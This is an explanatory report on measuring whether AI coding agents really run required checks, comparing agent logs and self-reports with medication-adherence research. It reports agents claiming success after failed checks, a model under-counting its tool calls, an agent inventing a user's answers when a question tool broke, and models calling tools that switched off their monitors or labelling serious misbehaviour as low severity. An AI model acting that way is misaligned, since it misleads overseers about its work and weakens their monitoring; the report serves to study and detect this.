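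*The Compliance Gap* attributes the pattern to training. Developers have trained many models on human ratings of their written answers. A rater can see a recorded reason and may reward it, but cannot see whether the model scanned the document first. On this account, models learn to follow the procedures that leave something visible in the answer and neglect the rest. The paper also argues mathematically that a gap between promises and actions should be expected when the reward depends only on text. It acknowledges that this argument does not apply to training that also rewards actions.

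The account is consistent with the difference between 97% and 4%, but it doesn't explain why models trained in broadly similar ways differ so much on a single task. In the comparison of three sources, Claude Sonnet 4 complied fully, GPT-4o reached 16%, GPT-4o-mini 4%, and the other three models 0%.

Compliance also depended on where the instruction appeared. In another experiment, the researcher placed identical instructions in the system prompt, the user's message, a tool's description, or several places at once. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instruction was in the tool description to 65% when it was repeated in several places. A vendor that relies on its scanner's description to tell agents when to call it may therefore see lower compliance than a team that puts the rule in the prompt. The models in this experiment are also old, so the size of the difference may have changed.

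### Rules taken from a system prompt

In all of these studies, the researchers began with a procedure they had chosen. A deployed agent may have dozens of rules in its system prompt, and someone has to find them before measuring compliance. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a tool called AgentPex that automates both steps. One set of language-model calls reads the prompt and extracts rules specific enough to check. Another compares the transcript with those rules and gives scores from 0 to 100.

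They applied it to 424 transcripts from a benchmark of customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. The agents did not write software, and they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are older than the models in the VISTA and Terminal-Bench tests. The work is still relevant because the benchmark's own score ignores most of the procedure, as grading of coding tasks usually does.

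In one transcript, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find the clashes and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex gave the agent 85, partly because it sent messages to the customer in the same step as a tool call, which its prompt prohibited. AgentPex also recorded that the agent did not look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations went through.

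The ban on combining messages with tool calls was an explicit rule, but the second lookup came from a plan that AgentPex generated for the task by predicting which steps a good agent would take. A second lookup is sensible because a cancellation can fail without an error message, but an evaluator should not count its absence as a broken instruction unless the prompt required it.

The score of 85 is not a compliance rate either. The evaluators weigh violations by severity, and the lowest score on a critical test caps the total. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps for the airline agent, but a single rule can apply many times in a conversation or not at all. A score like this can help a developer rank transcripts for review. To estimate how often the agent makes a particular check, the developer would still have to count how many times that check was due.

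### Why the rates cannot be pooled

| Study and agents | What the agents were told | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 14 current systems | Audit each page against the design | Audited runs | No audit in 73.0% |
| Same study | Look at the picture before writing each page | Audited runs | No picture opened in 44.5% |
| Same study | Fix any failure before declaring the job done | Audited runs | Success claimed after a failed check in 8.3% |
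| Same study, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Use the named framework | Runs that named a framework | Followed in 88.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, seven models | No added instruction to check | Editing turns | Check before the next editing turn in 6.2–13.6% |
| Same study | Reminder to run the changed code | Reminders | Check within two turns in 58–72% |
| Vercel | Skill available but optional | Test cases | Skill unused in 56% |
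| *The Compliance Gap*, six older models | Default wording, possibly without the rule | Files | 0% read individually |
| Same study | Do not read in batches | Files | 0–100% read individually, depending on the model |
| Same study | Scan and mask personal data first | Sessions | 4% average compliance |
| Same study | Record a reason for each decision | Sessions | 97% average compliance |

An average of these results would not describe any one agent or rule. Some rows show how often agents made a check they were told to make, but the baseline and optional-skill tests show how often agents checked without being told to. Rates of missed checks could be converted to rates of checks made by subtracting them from 100%, but some rates would still be per run and others per edit.

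If each edit and each check in the 20-edit session from the previous section had its own turn, Zhang and colleagues' method would give the session a rate of 30%. The session would count as compliant under a method that requires only one check per run.

Even the average within one study depends on which agents its researchers included. Five of the 14 systems in the VISTA tests used Codex, and six used Claude Code or Cursor. If each of these 11 systems contributed the same number of runs, the agent would have opened no picture in about 44% of them. With ten Codex systems instead of five, the figure would be about 53%, even though no agent had changed its behaviour.

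Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the task and the method of counting stay the same. The gap between 71.1% and 21.8% for unopened pictures is good evidence that agents differ, and the gap between 4% and 97% is good evidence that the older models treated some procedures very differently from others. Neither gap shows how often a new agent would follow a team's own rule.

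## What is good evidence that a check took place?

Every rate in the previous section depends on how the researchers decided that a check had happened. Suppose the agent in the 20-edit session reports at the end that it checked every edit. Its rate based on that report is 20/20. An evaluator who matches the check log to the edits finds timely calls for only six of them, which gives 6/20. The evaluator then opens the results of those six calls and finds that one scanned the wrong folder and another timed out, so the rate falls to 4/20, or 20%.

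These figures come from the agent's report, a record that it made a call, and a result that belongs to the right code. In medicine, the counterparts are a patient's report, a record that a pill bottle was opened, and the level of a drug in the blood. Reports are the easiest to collect, and medical researchers have measured how much accuracy they lose by relying on reports.

### Judging compliance from the agent's text

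*The Compliance Gap* used sessions from BS-Bench, the benchmark it introduced, to test whether people can tell from an agent's text if it followed a procedure. Ten volunteers without specialist training read the text output from 29 matched session pairs and classified each item as genuine, partial or false compliance. The main result excludes one volunteer who had information about the tool calls. The agent had complied in 15 of the 29 items, meaning it read at least 90% of the files individually. The majority of the nine remaining raters recognised none of the 15. They also agreed little with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

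This result shows that the raters failed to recognise honest sessions as honest, not that dishonest sessions fooled them. A rater who distrusted every message would also score 0 out of 15, but would catch every false claim. Random guessing could also produce the result. If each of the nine raters picked one of the three labels at random, and a majority means at least five raters, all 15 compliant sessions would go unrecognised about one time in ten.

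Six language models judged the same 29 items from text alone. They were right 40–53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%. *The Compliance Gap* compares these scores with the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, but labelling every item compliant would have scored 52% (15/29). The average judge did barely better than that, if at all. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that text is useful evidence, although 29 items are too few to show that it is useless.

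Scoring from the tool-call logs was at least 95% accurate, according to the paper. That figure is for a simpler yes-or-no classification, so the gap in accuracy between logs and text looks somewhat larger than it is.

### What the theorem rules out

*The Compliance Gap* also offers a mathematical argument that nobody can detect this kind of non-compliance from text alone. Let Y be the agent's text, and let B be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it did not. E[B | Y] is the share of sessions with that text in which the agent complied. The theorem concerns the remainder:

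D = B − E[B | Y]

It states that I(D; f(Y)) = 0 for any judgement f that uses only the text Y, where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof uses the data processing inequality, by which processing a message cannot add information the message lacked.

D is defined as what remains after the best possible prediction of behaviour from the text. The theorem doesn't limit how good that prediction can be. Suppose agents ran a scan in 90% of the sessions where the final message quotes the scanner's output, and in 10% of the others. Someone who read only the messages could then guess correctly whether a scan ran in 90% of sessions. The paper acknowledges that, in the extreme case, the text determines the behaviour and a reader can recover everything.

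The proof also assumes that D has the same distribution whatever the text is. This assumption fails in the scanner example, where D is either 0.1 or −0.9 when the message quotes the output, and either 0.9 or −0.1 when it does not. For a yes-or-no outcome, the assumption holds only if the text is no help in predicting the outcome or predicts it perfectly. The theorem therefore cannot show that text is weak evidence, because it nearly assumes this.

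To tell whether an agent scanned a file, an evaluator needs a record from outside the agent's own text, because an agent that skipped the scan can also write "I scanned the file."

### Reported and logged tool use

An agent can misreport how many tool calls it made, even though it is better placed to count them than an outside reader because they are usually still in its context. *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) tested the accuracy of such reports with Claude Opus 5. The model answered factual questions using web tools and was told to make at most three tool calls in some trials and at most eight in others. It then reported how many calls it had made, and Liu counted the calls in the transcripts of all 1,902 valid trials. The two counts differed in 579 trials (30.4%), and in all of these the model reported fewer calls than it had made.

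The choice of record changed the outcome of the experiment. The model exceeded the limit in 2.1% of trials according to its own count, but in 15.5% according to the transcripts. Liu had registered in advance a requirement that this share stay below 5% in each group of trials. Every group met the requirement according to the self-reports, but eight of the nine failed it according to the transcripts, and Liu classed the experiment as inconclusive.

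Miscounting fits the errors better than concealment does, even though they all run in one direction. If the errors were meant to hide overruns, they should be most common where the limit is tight. Under the three-call limit, 70.6% of trials reached or exceeded the limit, but the counts differed in only 14.9%. Under the eight-call limit, 20.5% reached it, and the counts differed in 49.8%. Longer sequences of calls seem to have been harder to count.

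Under-reporting made the model look more compliant with Liu's rule, which set a maximum, but it would make an agent look less compliant with a rule that requires a minimum number of checks. The 30.4% comes from one model answering questions, so it is not an estimate for coding agents. Coding agents do make errors that make them look better, as in the 8.3% of VISTA runs where the agent claimed success after a failed check.

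### Reports, pill counts and drug levels in HIV trials

The clearest medical evidence against relying on self-report comes from trials of drugs meant to prevent HIV infection. Two trials, FEM-PrEP and VOICE, enrolled women in several African countries and found no protective effect. Participants had reported taking the drugs almost as instructed, but blood samples later showed that most had not.

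*A systematic review of adherence to oral pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* gives the drug detection rate for VOICE and figures for FEM-PrEP and two trials with better results, iPrEx and TDF2. The other two VOICE figures come from a summary in NEJM Journal Watch.

| Trial | Adherence by self-report | Adherence by pill or product count | Drug detected in participants who stayed HIV-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
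| FEM-PrEP | 95% | 88% | 24% |
| VOICE | 90% | 86% | 29% |
| iPrEx | 95% | over 90% | 51% |
| TDF2 | 94% | 84% | 80% |

Reported adherence was between 90% and 95% in all four trials, while drug detection ranged from 24% to 80%. You could not tell from self-reports whether most people in a trial took the drug or most did not. The measure in the last column is also easier to meet than the others, because someone who takes only some doses can still have detectable drug in the blood.

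In VOICE, women's reports that they had not taken their tablets were much more reliable than reports that they had. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) compared the measures in a random sample of 472 women. Among those assigned tablets, 11 told an interviewer that they had taken none in the past week, and blood tests found no sign of recent use in any of them. Another 295 said they had taken at least one dose, but the tests found no sign of recent use in 197 of them (67%).

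Combining several weak measures did not help much. Van der Straten and colleagues built a statistical model from face-to-face interviews, computer questionnaires and counts of returned products. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 for tablets and 0.59 for the gel that VOICE also tested. These measures all depended on what the participant chose to say or bring back. An agent's final message, completed checklist and commit message have the same weakness, because the same model writes all three.

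Pill counts might seem more objective than women's own reports, but in FEM-PrEP they were about as unreliable. A pill count shows only how many pills did not come back to the clinic. The counts suggested that women had missed at most one day in 82% of the intervals between visits. Agot, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*, found that drug levels supported only 26.2% of these counts. Drug levels supported 38.0% of reports of taking a pill on at least six of the past seven days, but the laboratory test for those reports was easier to pass. When the researchers applied the test used for the counts to reports of "usually" or "always" taking the pills, drug levels supported 28.7%.

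To make honest answers easier, the FEM-PrEP interviewers told participants that nobody expected perfect adherence, gave no opinion on the answers, and left counselling to other people. Adding "report honestly" to an agent's prompt may be worth doing, but FEM-PrEP is a reason to compare the agent's reports with a log.

### When self-report agrees with the record

Self-report can perform much better. In *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation*, Lieb, Hepp and colleagues (2020) gave 78 kidney-transplant patients an electronic pillbox for three months and telephoned them every two weeks to ask about missed or late doses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the calls and the pillbox was 0.74 for missed doses and 0.88 for doses more than half an hour off schedule. Lieb and colleagues concluded that the two methods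 were equally accurate.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Patients reported an average of 0.26 missed doses over the study, while the box recorded 0.83. Their reports showed fairly well which patients missed more doses, but captured less than a third of the total the box recorded. The two measures also weren't fully independent, because the researchers used the patients' diaries to correct the box's records.

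The patients in this study also took nearly all their doses, and that alone makes a claim of adherence more credible. Suppose that two groups are equally honest: in each, everyone who takes a medicine says so, and 90% of those who don't take it also say they do. If 95% of a group take the medicine, a claim is true 95% of the time. If only 30% take it, a claim is true 32% of the time, which is close to the result in VOICE.

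The same arithmetic applies to agents. The statement "I ran the tests" is much less reliable from an agent that seldom runs them than from one that nearly always does. Before relying on such statements, an evaluator must compare a sample of them with the logs, separately for each agent and each kind of check.

### What a log of calls assumes

A log avoids many of these problems but has its own. In *Examining assumptions regarding valid electronic monitoring of medication therapy*, Denhaerynck, Schäfer-Keller and colleagues (2008) studied 250 kidney-transplant patients in Switzerland over three months to test four assumptions behind the use of electronic bottle caps. Each assumption has a counterpart for agents.

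| Assumption about patients | What the study found | Counterpart for a coding agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap records every opening | One cap failed (0.4%) | The log records every check call | Make known calls before and after the study, and look for them in the log |
| An opening means that the patient took the dose | 62% of patients reported a mismatch | A call means that a check finished on the right code | Compare the call's target and result with the edit |
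| Monitoring does not change behaviour | The odds of missing a dose rose by about 30% a month | The agent checks as often when its prompt does not mention a log | Run the same tasks with and without the mention |
| Monitored patients resemble the rest | 18% of participants refused the monitor | Logged sessions resemble unlogged ones | Compare their users, projects and harness versions |

The broken cap recorded every expected opening for two weeks and then fewer and fewer. The patient said he had taken more doses than the record showed, so an investigator used the cap for a week, and it recorded nothing. If an agent reports a scan that is missing from the log, an evaluator should likewise test whether the log is recording scans before counting the report as false.

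The mismatches between openings and doses affected most patients but few records. Patients' notes led to 1,084 corrections among 44,761 events (2.4%). In 28% of these cases, the patient had taken a pill out early to swallow later. In other cases, the patient had used a different supply, opened the wrong bottle, or opened the right one to show it to visitors. The corrections probably miss some errors because they depend on self-report, and patients who forget doses may also forget to write notes.

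A log entry can accurately record an agent's call without showing that the required check took place. In one real coding session, a user started a planning workflow in which the agent had to ask about design choices and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as final. The question tool was broken, and all 16 calls returned an acknowledgement with no answer. After each one, the agent named in its reasoning a choice that the user had supposedly made. It wrote these choices into the file, committed it and presented them as the user's decisions. The user then asked why there had been no questions and where the answers had come from.

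This agent complied 16 times out of 16 if we count only its calls, but a log that also stored the replies would have shown 16 failures. A useful record of a check must therefore include at least what the tool examined, whether it finished, and what it returned.

The assumption about changed behaviour applies differently to agents than to patients. Patients' adherence slipped mainly during the first five weeks, which suggests that they had been unusually careful while the monitor was new. The effect on the overall figures was small, with the share of correctly dosed days averaging 96.7% for the full period and 96.3% without the first 35 days. The study had no unmonitored group for comparison, so the decline may have had other causes.

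An agent that starts each session without memory of the last cannot get used to a log. Any effect of knowing about the log would therefore persist across sessions, and evaluators would not find it by looking for a decline. They can, however, record some sessions without telling the agent, an experiment that medical ethics usually prevents.

Pill organizers were more common among patients without a monitor (38.5%) than among those with a monitor (25.1%), probably because the monitoring bottle and the organizer were awkward to use together. Denhaerynck and colleagues found no significant sign that patients who refused or dropped out took their medicine less reliably, though the groups were small. A company that logs only the sessions run through its standard harness may similarly leave out the developers with the most unusual ways of working.

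### Planted faults

A drug level is good evidence that someone took the drug because it is hard to produce any other way. The nearest equivalent for a check is a result that an agent could hardly get without making the check. To get such a result, BS-Bench plants known errors in the files and calculates the share that the agent finds.

That share is not itself a compliance rate, because a real check can miss a fault and an agent can notice one without checking. Let s be the share of planted faults that a real check finds, f the share that the agent reports without a check, and d the share that it reports in the test. The estimated share of required checks that it made is:

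c = (d − f) / (s − f)

Suppose an evaluator plants a fault in each of 100 edits. In separate trials, the scanner finds 90% of such faults, and an agent without the scanner notices 20%. If the agent under test reports 55 of the 100 faults, the estimated share of edits it scanned is (0.55 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 50%. If agents actually notice 40% without scanning, the estimate drops to 30%, so the control trials matter as much as the test.

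The formula assumes that the agent notices faults equally often in edits it scans and edits it doesn't. It gives only an average, so it doesn't identify which edits went unchecked. Planted faults also can't be used to enforce a rule about how to check, because an agent may find them all with a forbidden batch tool. Someone might ship a planted fault by mistake, so they suit test projects better than live ones.

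### Stored results and repeated checks

On live projects, evaluators can store each scan result with a fingerprint of the scanned code. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file changes it. If the fingerprint in the scan record matches that of the delivered file, the scanner examined that exact version. Liu used this method to check the prompts given to the model. The program running the experiment stored a fingerprint of each prompt and would have discarded any trial whose prompt differed from the registered version. None of the 1,908 trials had a mismatch.

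If the agent can edit the results file, it can invent a passing scan with the correct fingerprint. The harness or the scanning service should therefore write the record and store it where the agent cannot edit it. Even a genuine record may describe a scan with most of its rules switched off, so it should also include the tool's version and settings.

A stored result does not show that the agent used it. The transcript can show that the harness added the result to the model's prompt, but what the agent does next is stronger evidence. If a scan reports a flaw on line 40 and the agent then repairs that line, the agent very probably used the result. A scan that finds no flaws requires no repair, so it does not provide this evidence.

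Repeating a check means running the same tool again on the saved code. If an agent reported that the tests passed but they fail on the same version under the same conditions, its report was probably false. The conditions matter because the script from the VISTA run with the missing wget program might pass on a computer that has wget, which would make the agent's false report of success look true. Scanners also receive new rules, so today's scan may find a flaw that last month's could not.

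Repeating a check shows what the result should have been, but not whether or when the agent made the original check. Repeating it also requires the exact code that existed at the time of the original check. Git keeps the committed versions, but the harness must save extra copies if an evaluator wants to repeat checks made between commits.

### Is any measure a gold standard?

Medical researchers have often called electronic monitoring the gold standard for measuring adherence. Denhaerynck and colleagues thought it did not yet deserve that name, and said that studies should test the devices, how patients use them, the effect of monitoring and the make-up of the sample. Agot and colleagues preferred measuring drug levels in trials like FEM-PrEP.

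Drug levels can mislead too. FEM-PrEP measured tenofovir, half of which disappears from the blood in about nine hours, so a dose shortly before a clinic visit can make a patient look adherent. A single sample may also be untypical. According to *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial*, levels fluctuated over time in 60% of the women tested. In the kidney-transplant study, variation in drug levels was not significantly associated with patients' reports or doctors' ratings, perhaps because diet, metabolism and other medicines also make levels vary.

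Some researchers respond by combining measures. Lieb and colleagues classed 6.4% of patients as non-adherent by doctors' ratings, 15.4% by drug levels and 28.6% by self-report, but 40.8% by at least one of the three. Classing patients as non-adherent when any one measure flags them catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. For agents, a disagreement between records is more useful as a reason to inspect the session than as a way to decide whether the check happened.

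Whether a measure counts as a gold standard depends on the question. For showing that a scan finished on the delivered code, a result written by the scanner, with a fingerprint matching that code, comes closer to a gold standard than any available measure of whether patients take their pills. It cannot show whether the agent scanned after each edit, which requires the order of events in the transcript. No record shows directly whether the agent took the findings into account.

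Evaluators also don't need the best evidence for every call. VOICE tested blood from a random sample of the women assigned active drugs, and a team can likewise examine the results of a random sample of calls. Suppose the log shows a timely call for 1,000 of 2,000 edits, and 80 of 100 calls chosen at random from those 1,000 finished on the right code. If the log missed no calls, an estimated 40% of edits (50% × 80%) had a timely check that finished on the right code.

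## What goes wrong when checks and work are counted in different logs?

Suppose a company requires its coding agents to run a scan after each edit. In one month, the scanner's log records 9,000 calls and the agents' work log records 10,000 edits, so the raw call ratio is 90%. An analyst then links individual calls to individual edits.

| Calls in the check log | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched to distinct edits | 7,000 |
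| Duplicates | 1,500 |
| From sessions absent from the work log | 500 |
| Total | 9,000 |

The matched compliance rate is 7,000/10,000, or 70%. The agents left 3,000 edits unscanned, three times as many as the raw ratio suggests.

In a true share, everything in the numerator also belongs to the denominator. The raw ratio of scan calls to edits isn't a true share, because a call in one log may not correspond to any edit in the other. If each call covers at most one edit, the agents could have scanned anywhere from 0 to 9,000 of the logged edits, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It could be higher than 90% if the check log has lost some calls.

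### Why the totals disagree

| Cause | Raises the ratio when | Lowers the ratio when |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions | Only the check log includes some sessions | Only the work log includes some sessions |
| Duplicates | The check log stores one call twice | The work log stores one edit twice |
| Subagents | The analyst misses their edits | The analyst misses their check calls |
| Clocks | Calls from outside the month appear to fall inside it | Calls from inside the month appear to fall outside it |
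| Event definitions | The work log counts a commit of several edits as one event | The work log counts an edit to three files as three events |

Several of these errors can occur together and partly cancel out, so a plausible ratio is not evidence that the logs agree.

Sessions often go missing from the work log because different products must be configured separately. According to Anthropic, settings on a developer's own device don't control the export of usage records from Claude Code's cloud sessions, and its Cowork product has separate settings. If a company configures only its laptops, its work log will lack the edits made in cloud sessions, but a scanner that serves both will still log the calls from those sessions.

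Duplicates can be real requests, as when an agent calls the scanner again after a timeout, or copies made by the logging system. Claude Code can export its records through the OTLP protocol. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* explains that if the connection fails before the server confirms receipt, the sender will typically send the data again, and the server may then hold two copies. The specification describes this as a deliberate trade-off to avoid the risk of losing data. An analyst can safely delete a second copy of the same record, but needs a counting rule for a second real request.

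An analyst who doesn't know where subagents' work is recorded can miscount it. OpenAI's agent service lists each subagent's turns separately from the main agent's, so a script that reads only the main list misses every subagent's edits. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* explains that an analyst can find out which agent ran a command by using the turn identifier stored with the command to retrieve the turn, then reading that turn's subagent identifier, which is empty for the main agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's traces instead place a subagent's tool calls under the call that started the subagent.

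A small difference between the logs' clocks hardly affects a monthly total, but it can reverse the order of an edit and its check. Suppose an agent makes an edit at 12:00:00 and scans it ten seconds later. If the scanner's clock is 30 seconds slow, its log records the scan at 11:59:40, before the edit. The check then looks as if it was missed. If the clock is 30 seconds fast, a scan made ten seconds before an edit appears to follow it. An evaluator can measure the clock difference by making a few calls at known times.

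Even with accurate clocks, two logs may record different moments of the same event. A pharmacy database can contain the dates when a doctor wrote a prescription, the pharmacy filled it, and the patient collected it. Healthcare Economist's *Why your measurement of medication adherence may be flawed* (2026) summarises a study by Zheng and colleagues that compared these dates for patients prescribed heart and blood-pressure medicines. The median share of days with medicine available was 74.7% using written dates and 79.4% using collection dates. Using written dates instead of fill dates moved more than 15% of patients across the 80% threshold for adherence. A check call likewise has a request time and a completion time, and a slow scan may start before the next edit and finish after it.

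### Why capping at 100% hides the error

Pharmacy researchers commonly use two measures of how well patients keep themselves supplied with medicine, one similar to the raw call ratio and the other to the matched compliance rate.

Medication possession ratio = (total days' supply dispensed ÷ days in the period) × 100

Proportion of days covered = (days with medicine available ÷ days in the period) × 100

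Suppose a patient collects 60 days' worth of tablets on day 1 of a 100-day period and another 60 days' worth on day 81. The possession ratio is 120/100, or 120%. But the first supply ran out after day 60, so the patient had tablets only on days 1 to 60 and 81 to 100. The proportion of days covered counts each day once, so it is 80%. The 40 days' worth left over at the end raises the possession ratio but can't fill the earlier gap.

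*A method for calculating adherence to polypharmacy from dispensing data records* (Arnet, Abraham and colleagues, 2013) gives a more realistic example with seven refills over 250 days. The possession ratio is 108%, or 120% if the last refill counts, even though the patient has no tablets for at least 25 days. The paper also cites an earlier analysis in which 11 calculation methods gave results from 63.5% to 104.8% for the same pharmacy data.

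Some researchers cap impossible values at 100%, as in the Korean study *Medical visits, antihypertensive prescriptions and medication adherence among newly diagnosed hypertensive patients*. In the 100-day example, this would give a perfect score to a patient who had no tablets for 20 days. Capping hides the error without correcting the count. It also doesn't change ratios below 100%, such as the fleet's 90%, which is 20 points too high.

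A ratio above 100% is more useful as a warning. *Understanding medication oversupply and its predictors in the outpatient departments in Thailand* treated ratios above 120% as a finding because they indicated that patients had received too much medicine. If a check log contains more calls than the work log contains edits, some calls have no separate edit to match, and an analyst should find out where those calls came from.

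The proportion of days covered can serve as a model for agents if early checks don't count toward later work. In the statin study *Statin adherence improves with age and subsequent treatment sequences*, an early refill counted from the day after the previous supply should have run out, because patients can save tablets for later. But a scan examines only the code that exists when it runs, so an extra scan today can't cover tomorrow's edit.

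### A reporting rate of 147%

Research on AI models has also produced a ratio well above 100%. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested whether models report their own misbehaviour when they have a tool for doing so. They gave four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, 150 non-coding prompts designed to tempt them into misbehaving. Some were mathematics or science questions with a planted hint or a supposedly leaked answer. Others asked for personal advice and included facts about the user, such as age, to test whether the model would tailor its advice to those facts.

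The models could call one tool to alert an AI monitor and another to alert a human. A separate model, GPT-5, then read each full session and flagged those with misbehaviour. Golchin and Wetter divided the number of calls by the number of flagged sessions.

| What the model was told | Calls divided by flagged cases |
|---|---|
| Using the tools is optional | 16% |
| Make at least one call | 87% |
| Your evaluation depends on making at least one call | 147% |

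The prompt instructed models to report misbehaviour but made using the tools optional, so the 16% is not quite a compliance rate.

The 147% can't be the share of cases that the models reported. Part of the excess comes from the instructions, which asked for a call in every session, whether or not the model had misbehaved. When a call was mandatory, GPT-5 flagged about 57% of gpt-oss-120b's sessions. If gpt-oss-120b had followed the instruction perfectly by making one call per session, it would have scored 175% (100/57).

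Some calls also satisfied the requirement without reporting anything, because the models could call tools that switched the monitors off. They called these tools 294 times, and 293 of those times a call was mandatory or rewarded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described one such call as "the simplest way to satisfy the tool-use requirement". The numerator in at least one of the paper's breakdowns includes these calls.

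Failed calls can inflate the count further. In another condition, the tool the model chose first failed twice before it would work. When two monitors were available, the most common response was to try the AI monitor and then call the human one (42% of runs), so a single case could produce two calls.

### Recall and precision

Two separate figures would show what a ratio such as 147% conceals. Recall is the share of flagged cases that the model reported. Precision is the share of calls that reported a distinct flagged case. Since both have the same numerator, dividing one by the other gives the original ratio:

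calls ÷ flagged cases = recall ÷ precision

For the fleet, recall is the matched compliance rate of 70% and precision is 7,000/9,000, or 78%. Dividing recall by precision (0.70/0.78) gives the raw ratio of 90%. The ratio exceeds 100% whenever precision is lower than recall. A ratio of 147% could come from a model that reported 74% of its misbehaviour, with a precision of 50%, or from one that reported only 15%, with a precision of 10%.

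Without these figures, the recall and precision of gpt-oss-120b can only be narrowed to wide ranges. When a call was mandatory, gpt-oss-120b made reports in about 72% of cases, and GPT-5 flagged about 57%. If gpt-oss-120b made at most one report per case, at least 29% of all cases were both reported and flagged (72 + 57 − 100). Its recall would then be between 51% and 100%, and its precision between 40% and 79%.

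A model can have high recall and miss the most serious cases. Suppose GPT-5 flags 100 cases, ten of them serious, and a model makes 147 calls that cover 80 of the minor cases and none of the serious ones. The ratio of calls to flagged cases is 147% and recall is 80%, but recall for serious cases is 0%.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that something similar happened in their study, and that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. This is true of the models' own labels, none of which was "high". But the models did report 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high severity, and they labelled 474 of these as low. In one case that GPT-5 rated high, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported a "low-severity bias". The evidence that models understate serious misbehaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that they never report it. To measure recall for serious cases, the same judge must rate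 both the reported cases and the full set.

### When the two records use different labels

Demographers call this kind of error numerator–denominator bias. To calculate a death rate for people with a university education, they may count deaths from death records and population from a census. But people report their own education in the census, while someone else reports it for their death record.

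Jasilionis and Leinsalu (2020), in *Changing effect of the numerator–denominator bias in unlinked data on mortality differentials*, measured the resulting error in Estonia, using data in which 95–98% of death records were linked to the same person's census entry. They calculated death rates once with everyone's education taken from the census, and once with the education of the dead taken from death records. The rates per 100,000 person-years for women aged 30 and over in 2012–2015 were as follows.

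| Education | Census label for everyone | Death-record label for the dead |
|---|---|---|
| High | 612 | 795 |
| Middle | 779 | 703 |

With consistent labels, women with a middle level of education had a death rate 27% higher than highly educated women, but with mixed labels it appeared 12% lower. Jasilionis and Leinsalu suggest that many informants described vocational courses taken after secondary school as higher education. The error was much smaller in 2000–2003, when the two methods gave death rates of 885 and 864 for highly educated women. A company that once found close agreement between its logs should therefore repeat the comparison, especially after changing its tools.

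The same reversal can happen when a company compares teams. Suppose teams A and B each make 1,000 edits, and A's agents scan 600 of theirs while B's scan 500. The work log assigns edits to teams by project, but the check log assigns scans by access key, and A's agents used B's key for 150 scans. Team A then appears to have scanned 45% of its edits and team B 65%. The combined rate of 55% is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

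### Linking each check to an edit

Linking individual records before counting them fixes this problem. An analyst can start by deleting stored copies and grouping the entries in both logs by session identifier. Sessions that appear in only one log need a separate count. In the fleet, the 500 calls from unlogged sessions may have covered real edits, so the 70% applies only to edits in the work log.

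Claude Code attaches a session identifier to its exported records by default, but the scanner's log needs one too. Claude Code's optional tracing feature, still in beta, can link the two logs more precisely. According to Anthropic, when tracing is on, each shell command receives an identifier for the tool call that launched it. If the scanner stores this identifier with its result, the analyst can tell which call produced which scan.

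Within a session, the analyst uses the file fingerprints described in the previous section to match each scan to the edit that produced the scanned version. If an agent undoes an edit, the file returns to an earlier version and the same fingerprint appears twice. The analyst then uses the time window to decide which edit the scan belongs to, counting a scan only if it came after the edit and before the rule's deadline.

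Time alone is a poor basis for linking a scan to an edit. If one agent edits a project at 12:00 and another scans its own work at 12:01, matching by time could credit the scan to the first agent. This false link raises the measured compliance rate. If an agent did scan its edit but the analyst fails to connect the two records, the missed link lowers the rate. *Reflections on modern methods* (Doidge and Harron, 2019) points out that the two errors can offset each other.

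Let p be the true share of edits that the agents checked, s the share of checked edits that the analyst links correctly, and f the share of unchecked edits that receive a false link. The measured rate is:

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the fleet's true check rate is 70%, and the analyst finds 90% of the real links but falsely links 10% of unchecked edits to a check. The measured rate is 63% + 3%, or 66%. If the analyst instead missed 700 real links and made 700 false ones, the measured rate would still be 70%, but 1,400 edits would have the wrong status. These errors matter if someone plans to go back and scan the edits the agents didn't check.

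Weak identifiers caused a sizeable undercount of infections in a study of children in intensive care at two English hospitals. *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records* (Harron, Wade and colleagues, 2014) linked admissions to laboratory records of bloodstream infections. With full identifiers, 1,496 of 20,924 admissions had an infection. The researchers then linked the records using only sex, date of birth and a phonetic code for the surname. The standard method, which accepts the best match above a threshold, found 1,316 or 1,287 infections, depending on the threshold. A method that used the probability of each doubtful match came closer, with 1,481 or 1,457.

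Harron and colleagues also simulated errors in the identifiers, and non-random errors gave the worst results. When errors were five times as common in one hospital's laboratory records as in the other's, the standard method roughly doubled the apparent difference in their infection rates. When errors were five times as common in the laboratory records that had a matching admission, the method found only 364 of 1,000 infections. Similarly, if one coding-agent harness often dropped the session identifier, its agents would seem to skip more checks than agents in other harnesses.

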